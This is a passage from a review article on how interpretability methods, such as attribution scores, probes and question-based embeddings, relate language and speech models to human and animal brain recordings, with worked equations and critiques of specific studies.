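A separate proposal is based on the network's architecture rather than on what it has learned. In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) propose a hypothetical mapping between the operations of a transformer and the layers of the cortical column, a small vertical unit of cortex. They offer it as an analogy to guide analysis and don't claim that the cortex literally runs the transformer's equations. Because all transformers have these operations, the mapping cannot by itself explain why one trained transformer predicts brain activity better than another.

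Researchers can also train a network directly on brain recordings and then interpret the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) does this with networks that turn neural activity into speech. It warns that even these networks may rely on shortcuts, so high accuracy does not guarantee that their internal patterns reflect how the brain works.

### What neuroscience offers interpretability

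In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that interpretability researchers are running into problems that neuroscientists have already faced, especially the habit of treating the location of a function as an explanation of it. For example, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech processing depends on, but they came to understand what the parts of those circuits do only after someone proposed a sequence of computational steps for them to carry out.

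A similar gap has appeared in language models. Researchers traced factual information to the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but Hase and colleagues (2024) found that knowing where a fact is stored does not reliably show where to edit it. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers misidentified the layers' role because nobody had spelled out, step by step, how the model produces the fact.

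Their remedy is to describe a mechanism at four levels. These are Marr's three, with an extra level for basic operations, or "primitives", between the algorithm and the implementation. Vilas and colleagues work through the recall of facts as an example:

- **Computation.** A fact is a triple $(S, R, A)$ of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). Given $(S, R, \bot)$, where $\bot$ marks the missing part, the system must return the attribute that makes the triple true.
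- **Algorithm.** One candidate raises the score of everything associated with France, such as Paris and the euro, and of everything associated with capitals, such as Paris and Tokyo. It does the same for the combination of the two, merges the scores and returns the highest, Paris.
- **Primitives.** A store of paired vectors could do the raising. One vector in each pair, the key, detects a pattern such as "France", and the other, the value, supplies the associated information.
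- **Implementation.** Both MLP layers and attention layers are capable of working as such a store.

A description this detailed can be tested and found wrong. If middle MLP layers retrieve attributes of the subject, some vectors in a layer's first weight matrix should respond strongly to tokens that name subjects, and the corresponding vectors in its second matrix should make the right attributes more likely. An untrained network should not show the same pattern. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to run "severe tests", which a false hypothesis would very probably fail. Researchers also need to test whether the method would reveal that the mechanism was absent if it were. One way is to try the method on a system whose design is already known.

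They also warn against expecting enough low-level detail to produce an explanation. Large projects to map the brain's wiring promised to explain cognition this way, but one critic they quote judged that these projects "overpromised and underdelivered". He and colleagues make the same point with the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have mapped all of its neurons and their connections, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. A complete list of a language model's features might be just as disappointing without a theory of what the model does with them.

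He and his colleagues concentrate on practical tools. They recommend studying a network's behaviour carefully before examining its internal workings, as psychologists do with human perception. In one of their examples, image classifiers were tested on altered pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and relied more on texture than on shape. Anyone who began by looking inside such a classifier for how it recognises shapes would have been studying the cue it relied on less.

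They also point out that interpretability researchers rarely use encoding models, which neuroscientists use constantly. An encoding model could predict a network layer's activations from the features already identified in it. The variance it failed to predict would measure how much of the layer was still unexplained. This is a good idea even without a comparison to brains, because researchers can tell little from a list of interpretable features about what is missing from it.

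In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare mechanistic interpretability to the cognitive revolution of the 1960s, which made mental representations and processing accepted subjects of study in psychology. Behaviourists had explained behaviour through stimuli and responses alone. Davies and Khakzar see the same approach in input scores, which rate how much each part of an input matters to the output, and in explanations of how an input would have to change to alter the output. They don't want to discard these older methods, and they acknowledge that some input scores already use internal activations.

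One proposal divides mechanistic interpretability into semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations. Most comparisons with the brain, including brain scores, provide evidence only about what a network represents.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) adopts a general method from the life sciences, which is to break a system into parts, identify which part performs which operation, and then combine the findings into a model. Biologists treat building the model as optional, but it is a demanding check because a model with a missing step will not reproduce the behaviour.

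### The claimed parallels, method by method

Many of these proposals pair a method for studying networks with one for studying brains. For example, linear probes correspond to multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA), which trains a classifier to tell what a person is seeing or doing from the pattern of activity across many voxels. The other pairs range from nearly identical procedures to loose comparisons.

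| Method | What it yields | Claimed counterpart | Use with brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | A score for each part of the input | Selective attention; maps of brain activity | Yes: Rahimi and colleagues, with people listening to stories |
| Linear probes, including concept vectors | Whether a layer contains information about a property | MVPA | Yes: neuroscientists routinely decode properties from voxels |
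| Top-activating inputs | The inputs that excite a unit most | Receptive-field mapping, which finds what a neuron responds to | Yes: a standard way to describe single neurons |
| Sparse autoencoders | A large dictionary of features, few of them active at once | Dimensionality reduction | Yes: Lepori and colleagues, with responses to language |
| Ablation and activation patching | The effect of removing or replacing a component | Lesions and temporary silencing | Yes: disrupting a model's word-length information ended its match to auditory cortex |
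| Circuit analysis | Connected components and the steps they perform | Neural circuits | The induction-head study compared heads with a theory of memory |
| Surrogate models | A simple model that imitates the network | Psychologists' models of behaviour | Mainly a proposal |
| Counterfactuals | A change to the input that would alter the output | Hypothetical and causal reasoning | Mainly a proposal |
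| Prototypes | Typical examples that resemble the input | Human categorisation | Mainly a proposal |

### Surrogates, counterfactuals and prototypes

The best-known surrogate method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Given a photograph that a classifier labels "cat", LIME divides it into patches, makes many copies with some patches hidden and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model to predict the output based on which patches are visible. Patches with large positive weights, perhaps the ones showing the ears, count as reasons for the label. Other surrogates, such as decision trees, imitate a network across all its inputs.

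Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, call this approach "artificial psychology" because it models behaviour without access to the process behind it. They object that a surrogate may give a plausible explanation based on pointy ears even when the network does not represent pointy ears. *XAI2Brain* notes that LIME's explanations can also change with how it hides patches and samples the copies. Budding and Zednik's objection also applies to brain research, because an encoding model is a kind of surrogate for a voxel.

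A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "the bank's model would have approved this loan if the applicant had earned £5,000 more". *XAI2Brain* describes counterfactuals as especially important for linking AI to the brain because people also reason about what might have been. But this makes the explanation similar to human reasoning, not necessarily the model. The loan model might be a simple formula that does no hypothetical reasoning. Counterfactuals might be more useful as stimuli. Researchers could search for pairs of nearly identical sentences that a language model treats very differently, then check whether people's brain responses to them also differ sharply.

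Prototype methods classify a new case by comparing it with typical examples, so the explanation for "heron" might be three stored photographs of herons. If the classifier decides this way, the explanation accurately describes its final step. *XAI2Brain* argues that such comparisons are closer to how people organise information. However, some prototype systems compare features from a large pretrained network, and the examples do not explain how that network computed the features. A claim about the brain would also need evidence that people compare the picture with similar examples, not just that they find the explanation natural.

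### How far the analogies hold

Probes and MVPA are the closest pair, but both can show only that information is present, not that anything uses it. He and colleagues quote a neuroscientific review: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation." Hu and colleagues give an example from each field. Researchers can decode the category of a picture from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that they do not need for the task they were trained on.

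A flexible probe may also perform the task itself. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme example of a language model that learns to write captions from the output of a fixed image network. The language model is technically a probe of the image network, but its captions are not evidence that the image network can write.

The two methods differ in whether researchers can alter the representations they find. For example, someone reading "I saw the boy and the girl" could take the girl to be the second person seen, but if the next word is "was", she is the subject of a new clause. A study described by He and colleagues found a language model's internal representations of such alternative readings and altered them, which changed the model's predictions. Researchers cannot rewrite a chosen pattern across thousands of voxels in a person's brain and observe how the person continues the sentence.

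Top-activating inputs and receptive fields both describe what excites a unit, which can be a poor guide to what the unit contributes. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be decoded after the researchers excluded the individually selective neurons. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity sometimes poorly predicts its importance to the task. Some selective units do matter, but other researchers established this only by manipulating them and changing the network's behaviour.

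The comparison between sparse autoencoders and dimensionality reduction is the least exact. Researchers use both to look for hidden factors behind patterns of activity, but neuroscientists usually assume that there are fewer factors than neurons, while researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume that there are more features than units. Hu and colleagues also report that separately trained autoencoders may find different individual features, even though together the features span much the same space. A brain region that matches one feature might therefore lose that match after the autoencoder is retrained.

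Ablating part of a model resembles silencing or destroying part of a brain, but the results can mislead in opposite directions. Temporarily silencing one song area in zebra finches impairs their singing immediately, while permanently destroying it impairs their singing only for a while. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, which makes the area seem more necessary than it is. In a transformer, later components can partly compensate for a missing attention head during the same run, to a degree that varies with the input, so the head can seem less important than it is. Evidence from people often comes from lasting damage such as strokes, so the comparison may be between a brain that has had months to adjust and a network that has not been retrained.

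More than one intervention is often necessary to show how the parts of a system depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which mice had to wait before making a movement, while neural activity in both halves of the motor cortex predicted what the mouse would do. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either side could evidently maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown. An attention head whose removal changes nothing may have a similar backup, and a researcher would have to remove both to find out.

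## Do scores of which inputs matter to a model predict brain activity?

Scores of which inputs matter to a model predict brain activity to a degree. Attribution methods produce these scores by measuring how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. Researchers have related them to the brain in two ways. Some score each word of a story by how much it helped a language model predict the next word, then use the scores instead of the model's activations to predict listeners' brain activity. Others predict brain activity from activations as usual, then score each word by how much it contributed to that prediction. The first kind of study suggests that language models and brains weigh words in related ways, while the second suggests that they rely on largely different words. These findings are compatible only because the two kinds of scores measure different things.

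### How to score a word

Let $f$ be the output to explain, such as the raw score a language model gives to the word that actually came next. Each earlier word $i$ enters the model as a vector $e_i$. The gradient $\partial f/\partial e_i$ measures how fast $f$ would change if each number in that vector changed slightly. Two simple methods condense it into one score per word:

$$\text{gradient norm}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_1 \qquad\qquad \text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i = \left\lVert e_i \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

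The first adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The second multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the word's vector and takes the length of the resulting vector.

Gradients can miss an input that matters. Suppose an output rises in step with an input until both reach 1, then stays flat, and the input is currently 2. The gradient there is zero, so both methods give the input no credit, although the output would be lower without it. Integrated gradients avoids this by choosing a baseline input $x'$, often all zeros, and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

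$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is how much the input raised the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Erasure scores a word's importance without using gradients. Researchers remove or mask the word, run the model again and record how far the output falls. SHAP extends this idea to combinations of inputs by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and scoring each input by the average change it causes. The number of combinations doubles with every extra input, so researchers usually estimate SHAP scores from samples.

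Layer conductance applies integrated gradients to the inside of a network. For an internal unit $h$, it counts only the part of the effect that passes through that unit:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_h = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

with both derivatives taken along the same line. Adding up the units in a layer gives a score for the layer.

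These methods can disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, $f = x_1 x_2$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and the methods divide the credit like this:

| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| Erasure (set the input to 0) | 1 | 1 |
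| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The rows are correct answers to different questions. Erasure gives each input full credit because removing either one reduces the output to zero. Integrated gradients splits the credit between the inputs with one baseline, but gives it all to $x_2$ with the other because $x_1$ doesn't change from that baseline.

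The choice of $f$ also matters. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution score for a generative language model has no meaning until researchers specify what they are explaining. In a brain study, they could explain either the word that came next in the story or the word the model thought most likely. The earlier words can get different scores depending on which output is chosen.

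### Heatmaps of pictures

With images, attribution methods usually produce a heatmap over the picture. Grad-CAM, which *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) describes as the most common choice in earlier comparisons of people and image networks, works on a late layer whose channels each respond to some visual pattern at every location. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, it averages the gradient of the class score over each channel to get a weight $w_k$, adds up the channels $A^k$ in proportion to their weights and keeps only the positive part:

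$$\text{heatmap} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

The heatmap is coarse because late layers have low resolution, a drawback that *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) also notes. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a score backwards from the output and keeps the total the same at each layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

Those earlier comparisons mostly concerned people's behaviour. Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) extended them to neural recordings in *MAPS*. They applied 12 attribution methods to 11 image networks and found that heatmaps differed far more between methods than between separately trained copies of the same network. To compare the methods, they masked all but the highest-scoring pixels in each picture and tested who could still recognise the object.

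In a test with 56 participants, 40 pictures and two answers to choose from, people still chose correctly 84% of the time when only 5% of the pixels were visible. The masks were made with the network that best matched human behaviour and the best-performing attribution method, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the picture.

For the neural test, Muzellec and colleagues recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques and trained a decoder to identify objects from the recordings. They then compared which pictures were easy or hard for the decoder with which were easy or hard for a network given masked versions. The match was better with masks from the best method than with masks from the worst, across six levels of masking (p = 0.017). Because the recordings were made with unmasked pictures, this result shows that the best heatmaps preserve what the network needs to resemble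 the cortex, but not whether the neurons depend on the same pixels. Testing that would require recording from the monkeys while they viewed the masked pictures.

### Scores from a language model as predictors

In *Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning*, Russo, Ciarlo and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at this with language. They reanalysed existing scans of 27 Italian speakers listening to a 12-minute story, and used gradient × input to score how much each preceding word mattered to an Italian version of GPT-2. They then tested whether the scores explained brain activity better during the story than during the same recording played backwards, which sounds similar but contains no language.

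The scores significantly predicted activity in just 17 of 1,000 brain regions, mostly in the left temporal lobe, and only when the model had at least 60 seconds of context. Surprisal, a single number measuring how unexpected each word was to the same model, predicted activity in 144 regions and worked at every context length. Russo and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the brain weighs earlier words by a mechanism similar to the model's.

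Rahimi and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, with 150 recordings of 147 people listening to stories. They used three language models: GPT-2 (124 million weights), Phi-2 (2.7 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion). They moved a ten-word window through each story one word at a time. At each step, an attribution method scored the ten words by how much each contributed to the model's score for the actual next word. Each word therefore received ten scores, one for each position in the window. These ten scores replaced the 768 GPT-2 activations per word normally used in an encoding model.

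Of the four scoring methods tested (gradient norm, gradient × input, integrated gradients and erasure), the first two predicted brain activity significantly better than the others, so most of the analysis used them. Prediction accuracy peaked in and around Heschl's gyrus, the site of the primary auditory cortex, where it reached about 60% of the noise ceiling for all three models, or roughly a third of the explainable variance.

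A peak in the auditory cortex may reflect a confound, like Toneva's word-length confound. The pipeline also summed the scores of all the words in each scan, so the totals rose when the speaker talked faster. But the scores explained some variance beyond the controls for sound and word rate, both in the auditory cortex and in higher language regions.

The scores were higher for content words such as nouns than for prepositions, and highest for interjections. They were also higher for words at the beginning and end of the window. Either pattern could be the extra information that helps predict brain activity, but the study did not test which one does.

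Attribution scores predicted brain activity better than activations did in the auditory cortex, while activations did better in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, two regions involved in combining meanings. When Rahimi and colleagues compressed the activations to 20 numbers, attribution scores still did better in four of the nine regions they compared, so the advantage was not just a result of having fewer features to fit. The comparison was also uneven because the activations drew on a context of a thousand tokens or more and the attributions on ten words. Rahimi and colleagues suggest that attribution, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word, suits regions that follow rapid changes in the input, while activations suit regions that build up meaning over time.

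The timing of the scores is also a problem. When a word is first in the window, its score reflects how much it helped the model predict a word ten places later, but the analysis assigns that score to the moment the listener heard the earlier word. The features can therefore carry information about words the listener had not yet heard. Rahimi and colleagues describe ten words as about a second of speech, but at the average pace of their stories, ten words took 3 to 4.5 seconds.

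This need not be a flaw if the brain uses a word to prepare for what follows. But the scores depend on which words followed, so they could also predict brain responses to those later words, especially since fMRI blurs responses over several seconds. Rahimi and colleagues leave the question open and note that answering it might require a control that uses only past information. The size of the match is hard to interpret until someone runs that control.

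### What the layers reveal

Rahimi and colleagues used layer conductance to test which layers' scores best predicted each voxel. Early layers, such as layers 1 to 3 of GPT-2's 12, best predicted many voxels in the auditory regions. In higher language regions, the best predictors were a mixture of early and late layers. The last layer was also often the best predictor throughout the cortex, including in the auditory regions.

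The popularity of the last layer has a mundane explanation. Its conductance fell almost entirely on the most recent word in the window, whatever that word was. Across its ten positions, every word therefore had nearly the same scores:

$$(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$$

Adding up the scores of the $n$ words in a scan gives nine zeros and an $n$, so the last layer's features only counted the words the listener heard during each scan. Much of this follows from the architecture, because a transformer computes its prediction from the final position, and no attention remains after the last layer to bring in information from earlier words.

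The last layer's conductance explains part of a language model and predicts activity across much of the cortex, but the prediction seems to come from the pace of speech. Rahimi and colleagues could discover this because each of their ten numbers had a known meaning. It would have been much harder to notice with 768 activations.

The other layer results are less clear. Early layers in all three models distinguished between types of word, which might explain why they predict activity in the auditory cortex well. But sensitivity to word type was linked to the auditory regions only in GPT-2. Llama 2 showed no consistent pattern, and Phi-2 showed the reverse. The researchers also did not repeat the sound and word-rate controls for individual layers.

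Layers that mattered more to the model's predictions also tended to be the preferred layer for more voxels, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.91. The relationship held without the last layer. Without the first and last three layers, however, the correlation fell to 0.57 in Llama 2 and to 0.45 in Phi-2, where it was no longer significant.

### Tracing a brain prediction back to the words

Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, reversed the method by applying attribution to the brain predictions themselves. They started with an ordinary encoding model. Because its regression is linear, they could attach its weights to the language model as an extra output layer, creating a single network that predicts voxel responses from words. They then used integrated gradients to score each word by its effect on the error of the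 brain prediction, and compared these scores with scores of the same words' effects on the error of the next-word prediction.

The brain data came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in a scanner, one word every half-second. The five language models had one to two billion weights each. Three were transformers, one was a state-space model (which processes text without attention), and one combined the two designs.

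To measure overlap, Proietti and colleagues took the smallest set of words that accounted for a given share of the total score in each task. They then divided the number of words in both sets by the number in either:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|W_{\text{brain}} \cap W_{\text{next word}}|}{|W_{\text{brain}} \cup W_{\text{next word}}|}$$

If the top words were "Harry", "dragon" and "ran" for predicting brain activity and "Harry", "the" and "of" for predicting the next word, the sets would share one of five distinct words, an overlap of 0.2. The actual overlap was about 0.1 to 0.2 for the words that accounted for the top 10% of the scores. This was above chance, but the most important words were largely different.

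Next-word prediction relied mainly on words that carried grammatical information. Brain prediction also used grammar, but gave more weight to meaning and to story elements such as characters, emotions and actions. The words important for next-word prediction clustered at the very beginning and end of the context, while those important for brain prediction were mostly recent but more spread out. One model, Llama 3.2, showed an odd pattern of regular peaks, which disappeared when the researchers smoothed the scores over noisy copies of the input.

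The low overlap is fairly robust. It also appeared with gradient × input, with the smoothed scores and in a second dataset of people reading autobiographical stories. Results were similar when the brain prediction used words from one or two scans instead of four, so the low overlap doesn't seem to come from combining scans, which could have spread the scores artificially.

The test of whether the scores identify the right words was more convincing for next-word prediction than for brain prediction. Replacing the top-scoring words badly damaged next-word prediction, while replacing random words had little effect. Replacing random words also badly damaged brain prediction, and replacing the top-scoring words damaged it at least as much. Proietti and colleagues take this as a sign that brain prediction depends on context spread over many words. That is plausible, but it also means that the brain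 scores distinguish important words from the rest less clearly.

### How both results can be true

Rahimi and colleagues found that attribution scores for next-word prediction predict brain activity, while Proietti and colleagues found that next-word prediction and brain prediction depend on different words. A toy model shows why these findings do not conflict. Suppose a layer has two activations, one tracking grammar and the other tracking topic. The word "the" affects the grammar activation, and "dragon" affects the topic activation. If the next-word prediction uses only the grammar activation and a voxel's response follows only the topic activation, attribution gives "the" all the credit for the next word and "dragon" all the credit for the voxel, with no overlap.

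The next-word scores could still predict the voxel's response. Passages with many grammatical words contain fewer words like "dragon", so the voxel's response tends to fall when the next-word scores rise. A regression can use this relationship by giving the scores a negative weight. This only requires the scores and the response to vary together over time, whether or not the same words matter to the brain and the model.

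Proietti and colleagues similarly interpret their result to mean that predicting brain activity and predicting the next word use different information from the same representations. Training on next-word prediction may therefore produce the features that match the brain even if the brain weighs words differently than next-word prediction does.

Differences between the experiments probably matter too. Rahimi and colleagues studied listeners, and their best results came from the auditory cortex, where the pace of speech has a large effect. The *Harry Potter* readers saw exactly four words per scan, so word rate could not have contributed. Proietti and colleagues also averaged the prediction error over every voxel they recorded, and the important words might be different for the language network alone.

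Together, the studies weaken Russo and colleagues' conclusion that the brain has a similar mechanism for weighing words. If it did, the words that matter for predicting brain activity should overlap more with those that matter for predicting the next word. But this evidence is indirect, because Proietti and colleagues explained a model's prediction of brain activity, not the activity itself. If readers relied on a word in a way that the model's activations did not capture, the method would miss it.

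### When the methods disagree

Attribution methods commonly disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Attribution methods can also be biased. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) distinguishes lexical bias, a systematic preference for certain words, from a preference for certain positions. The latter could matter a great deal in a study like Rahimi and colleagues', where the ten features are positions. Part of what the regression learns might then come from the attribution method rather than the language model.

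This makes it difficult to interpret the success of the simple gradient scores. Integrated gradients predicted the brain less well, although many researchers would expect it to describe the model more accurately because it satisfies completeness and copes better with inputs whose effect has levelled off. It may have been less accurate here, perhaps because its baseline, a row of blank vectors, is unlike any text the model saw in training. Or the simple scores may have tracked some property of the words, such as whether they carry content, that the auditory cortex also responds to. The comparison with erasure is also inexact, because erasure measured changes in the next word's probability, while the gradient methods used the raw score.

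There is a reasonable case that a good match with the brain could show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model does. People tend to prefer explanations that confirm what they already believe, whereas a brain recording does not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. If a model and a brain share some computation, an accurate account of the model should predict the brain better than an inaccurate one. Muzellec and colleagues offer partial support from pairs of networks, where they could compare the heatmaps directly. In most cases, the methods that gave two networks more similar heatmaps also made their behaviour on masked pictures more similar. Behaviour alone therefore carries some information about explanations.

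But the argument assumes that the model and the brain share a computation, which is what these studies are trying to find out. A faithful explanation could match the brain badly if they don't, and an unfaithful one could still match it well. Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, an image method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, draws much the same heatmap even with random numbers in place of the network's weights. The heatmap might still predict activity in the visual cortex, because its contents come largely from the picture. A list of how often each word occurs in English might likewise predict some brain activity in listeners without explaining anything about GPT-2.

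Faithfulness is easier to test on the model itself. Proietti and colleagues masked the words that a method ranked highest and checked whether the output changed more than when they masked random words. Researchers can also randomise the model's weights and recompute the scores. If the new scores predict brain activity equally well, the match did not depend on anything the model had learned.

Rahimi and colleagues reach a similar position. They treat a match with the brain as useful outside evidence about an explanation if researchers also work out what the scores contain, but not as "validation on its own". They suggest testing whether more faithful methods generally match the brain better. This test would require an independent measure of faithfulness and many more methods than the four they compared.

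## Can features that people can name explain the match?

Features that people can name explain most of the match between speech models and the brain. Researchers take features with a plain meaning, such as the pitch of a sound or whether a sentence mentions a place, and measure how much of the network's brain prediction they can reproduce. If the features predict a brain recording as well as the network's activations do, they can explain that part of the match without relying on an opaque network. Whatever the activations predict beyond the features remains unexplained. The calculation is the same as in variance partitioning, but here the named features are the candidate explanation, not just a nuisance to control for.

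### What a speech model adds

Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, tested this on electrodes inside the skull. The journal *PLOS Computational Biology* published the study in October 2026. It uses recordings from nine epilepsy patients who listened to half an hour of a podcast, with 1,268 electrodes between them. The three speech models were Whisper, which learned to transcribe and translate speech, and HuBERT and WavLM, which learned to fill in hidden stretches of audio. The researchers compared them with six families of named features:

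- **Spectrogram:** the energy in each of 32 frequency bands over the last half-second.
- **Modulation:** how quickly the sound changes over time and across frequencies.
- **Speech presence:** the probability that someone is speaking.
- **Phonemes:** which of 39 speech sounds occurred.
- **Grammar:** each word's part of speech and its role in the sentence.
- **Meaning:** GPT-4's answers to 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, alone and with the few seconds of speech before it.

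The main measure was the proportion of a speech model's explained variance that the named features could also explain. In the earlier worked example, where a network explained 0.07 of the variance and shared 0.04 with the controls, this proportion would be 57%. For the speech models, the proportion was above 95% in the earliest layers and fell in later ones, but it was still about 80% in the layers that best predicted brain activity.

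| Speech model | Share of its match that named features explain | Correlation, model alone | Correlation, model plus named features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 79% | 0.073 | 0.085 |
| HuBERT | 85% | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| WavLM | 81% | 0.073 | 0.085 |

The correlations are low because most of the electrodes were outside the areas that respond to speech. The best electrodes reached about 0.7.

Adding the named features improved every model more than adding a second layer or a second speech model did. They helped because the spectrogram restores some acoustic detail that later layers lose as they gain information about words. HuBERT's first layer captured 90% of what the spectrogram could predict about the brain, but this share fell as low as 61% in a later layer. Over the same layers, phonemes, grammar and meaning became easier to recover.

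Meaning needed a separate test, because words with different meanings also sound different. Shimizu and colleagues first measured how well the 56 questions predicted brain activity beyond what sound, phonemes and grammar could predict, and found a significant contribution in part of Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. They then checked how much of this contribution the speech models could also supply. Whisper supplied 44%, HuBERT 37% and WavLM 39%. With further controls for how common and how predictable each word was, the figures fell to 40%, 28% and 32%. So speech models contain some information about meaning that helps predict brain activity and that lower-level features cannot explain, though less than half of what the questions capture. The share grew with model size, which may be why an earlier study that used middle layers of a small Whisper model concluded that speech models lack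 such information.

The four-fifths figure depends partly on the researchers' choice to summarise each model by its last activation in each quarter-second of audio. Averaging over the quarter-second instead improved the models' predictions and lowered the shared proportion by about five or six percentage points. The result also comes from one podcast. Shimizu and colleagues point out that shared variance does not show that a speech model computes phonemes, or that the brain represents them in the same form.

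The unexplained fifth grew with depth and model size, and was largest in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, which handle more abstract aspects of language. These six families therefore do not fully explain why larger speech models predict the brain better.

### Turning questions into features

The questions in the "meaning" family come from a method that Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) developed for fMRI in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*. They prompted GPT-4 for yes-or-no questions that might help predict brain responses to stories, and got 674. Smaller language models then answered every question about every ten-word stretch of the stories. The answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, replaced activations as the input to an ordinary encoding model. A final selection step discarded questions that added little.

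Take an imaginary voxel in a region that responds to places, and a model with just three questions. The fitted weights are 0.5 for "Does the input mention a specific location?", −0.2 for "Does the input include dialogue?" and 0.1 for "Does the input mention time?". The voxel's predicted response is the sum of the answers $a_q$ multiplied by their weights $w_q$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_q w_q\, a_q$$

For "we drove through the night and reached Chicago before sunrise", the answers are yes, no and yes, so the prediction is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. For "I said, where have you been, and he just laughed", the answer is yes only for the dialogue question, so the prediction is −0.2. The real pipeline also makes the usual adjustments for the timing of the scans, but anyone can still trace a prediction back to the answers that produced it.

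Benara and colleagues fitted such models to the brain activity of three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of stories. The questions predicted this activity 26% better than Eng1000, an older set of 985 features based on which words tend to occur near each other. The questions also did slightly better than BERT, an early language model, but 7% worse than the best of several LLaMA models. The team reported smaller models for only one participant, and for that person 29 questions were enough to beat Eng1000, with a correlation of 0.122 against 0.118.

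Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, reduced 606 questions to 35 and reported a stronger result. Across eight people, the 35 questions predicted brain activity 12% better than LLaMA's activations did. With only five stories of training data per person, the advantage rose to 43%.

In a signed review in *Open reviews*, the reviewer finds the work solid but doubts that the questions outperform the language model's activations. LLaMA clearly did better in one of the three original participants. It was also at a disadvantage because it received only ten words of context and is designed to use much more. The researchers had compressed each person's roughly 100,000 voxels to 100 components before fitting, which might favour a small model. The 43% improvement was from a correlation of about 0.015 to about 0.025.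 The reviewer would accept that the questions perform "on par" with the activations, which is still remarkable for 35 features that fit on one page.

On the podcast recordings that Shimizu and colleagues used, the 35 questions combined with sound features predicted brain responses about as well as GPT-2 XL. According to the review, the questions alone were among the weakest predictors, while language-model activations did well without the sound features. The activations must therefore contain information that helps predict fast electrical responses and is absent from the answers to the 35 questions.

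### What the weights mean

Because every voxel has a weight for every question, each question yields a map of the brain. The map for locations had high weights in three regions known to respond to places. Singh and colleagues also matched 27 of the questions to maps in Neurosynth, a database that combines maps from thousands of published brain-imaging papers. The correlation was positive for 26 of the 27 but averaged only 0.17. The average is low partly because some pairs were poor matches, such as a question about time paired with experiments on timing. For comparison, one person's maps correlated at 0.30 on average with those of the other two.

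These checks suggest that the maps reflect something real. It is less clear whether the brain uses the same categories as the questions. As in the earlier toy example, a model could replace its features for "location" and "journey" with their sum and difference and predict equally well, but the two maps would change. The reviewer in *Open reviews* raises this problem and asks what a map of "journey" voxels explains. Some of the maps are also odd, with positive weights in early visual areas for questions about texture and introspection, although the participants were only listening.

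The answers can also be wrong without much effect on the brain score. To save computing time, Benara and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the original answers. It disagreed with them about one time in nine, yet the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Errors average out because each prediction draws on many questions and many words. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature measures the property named in its question. Someone has to check a sample of the answers by hand, which is possible for answers to questions but not for a model's raw activations.

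### Describing a voxel in words

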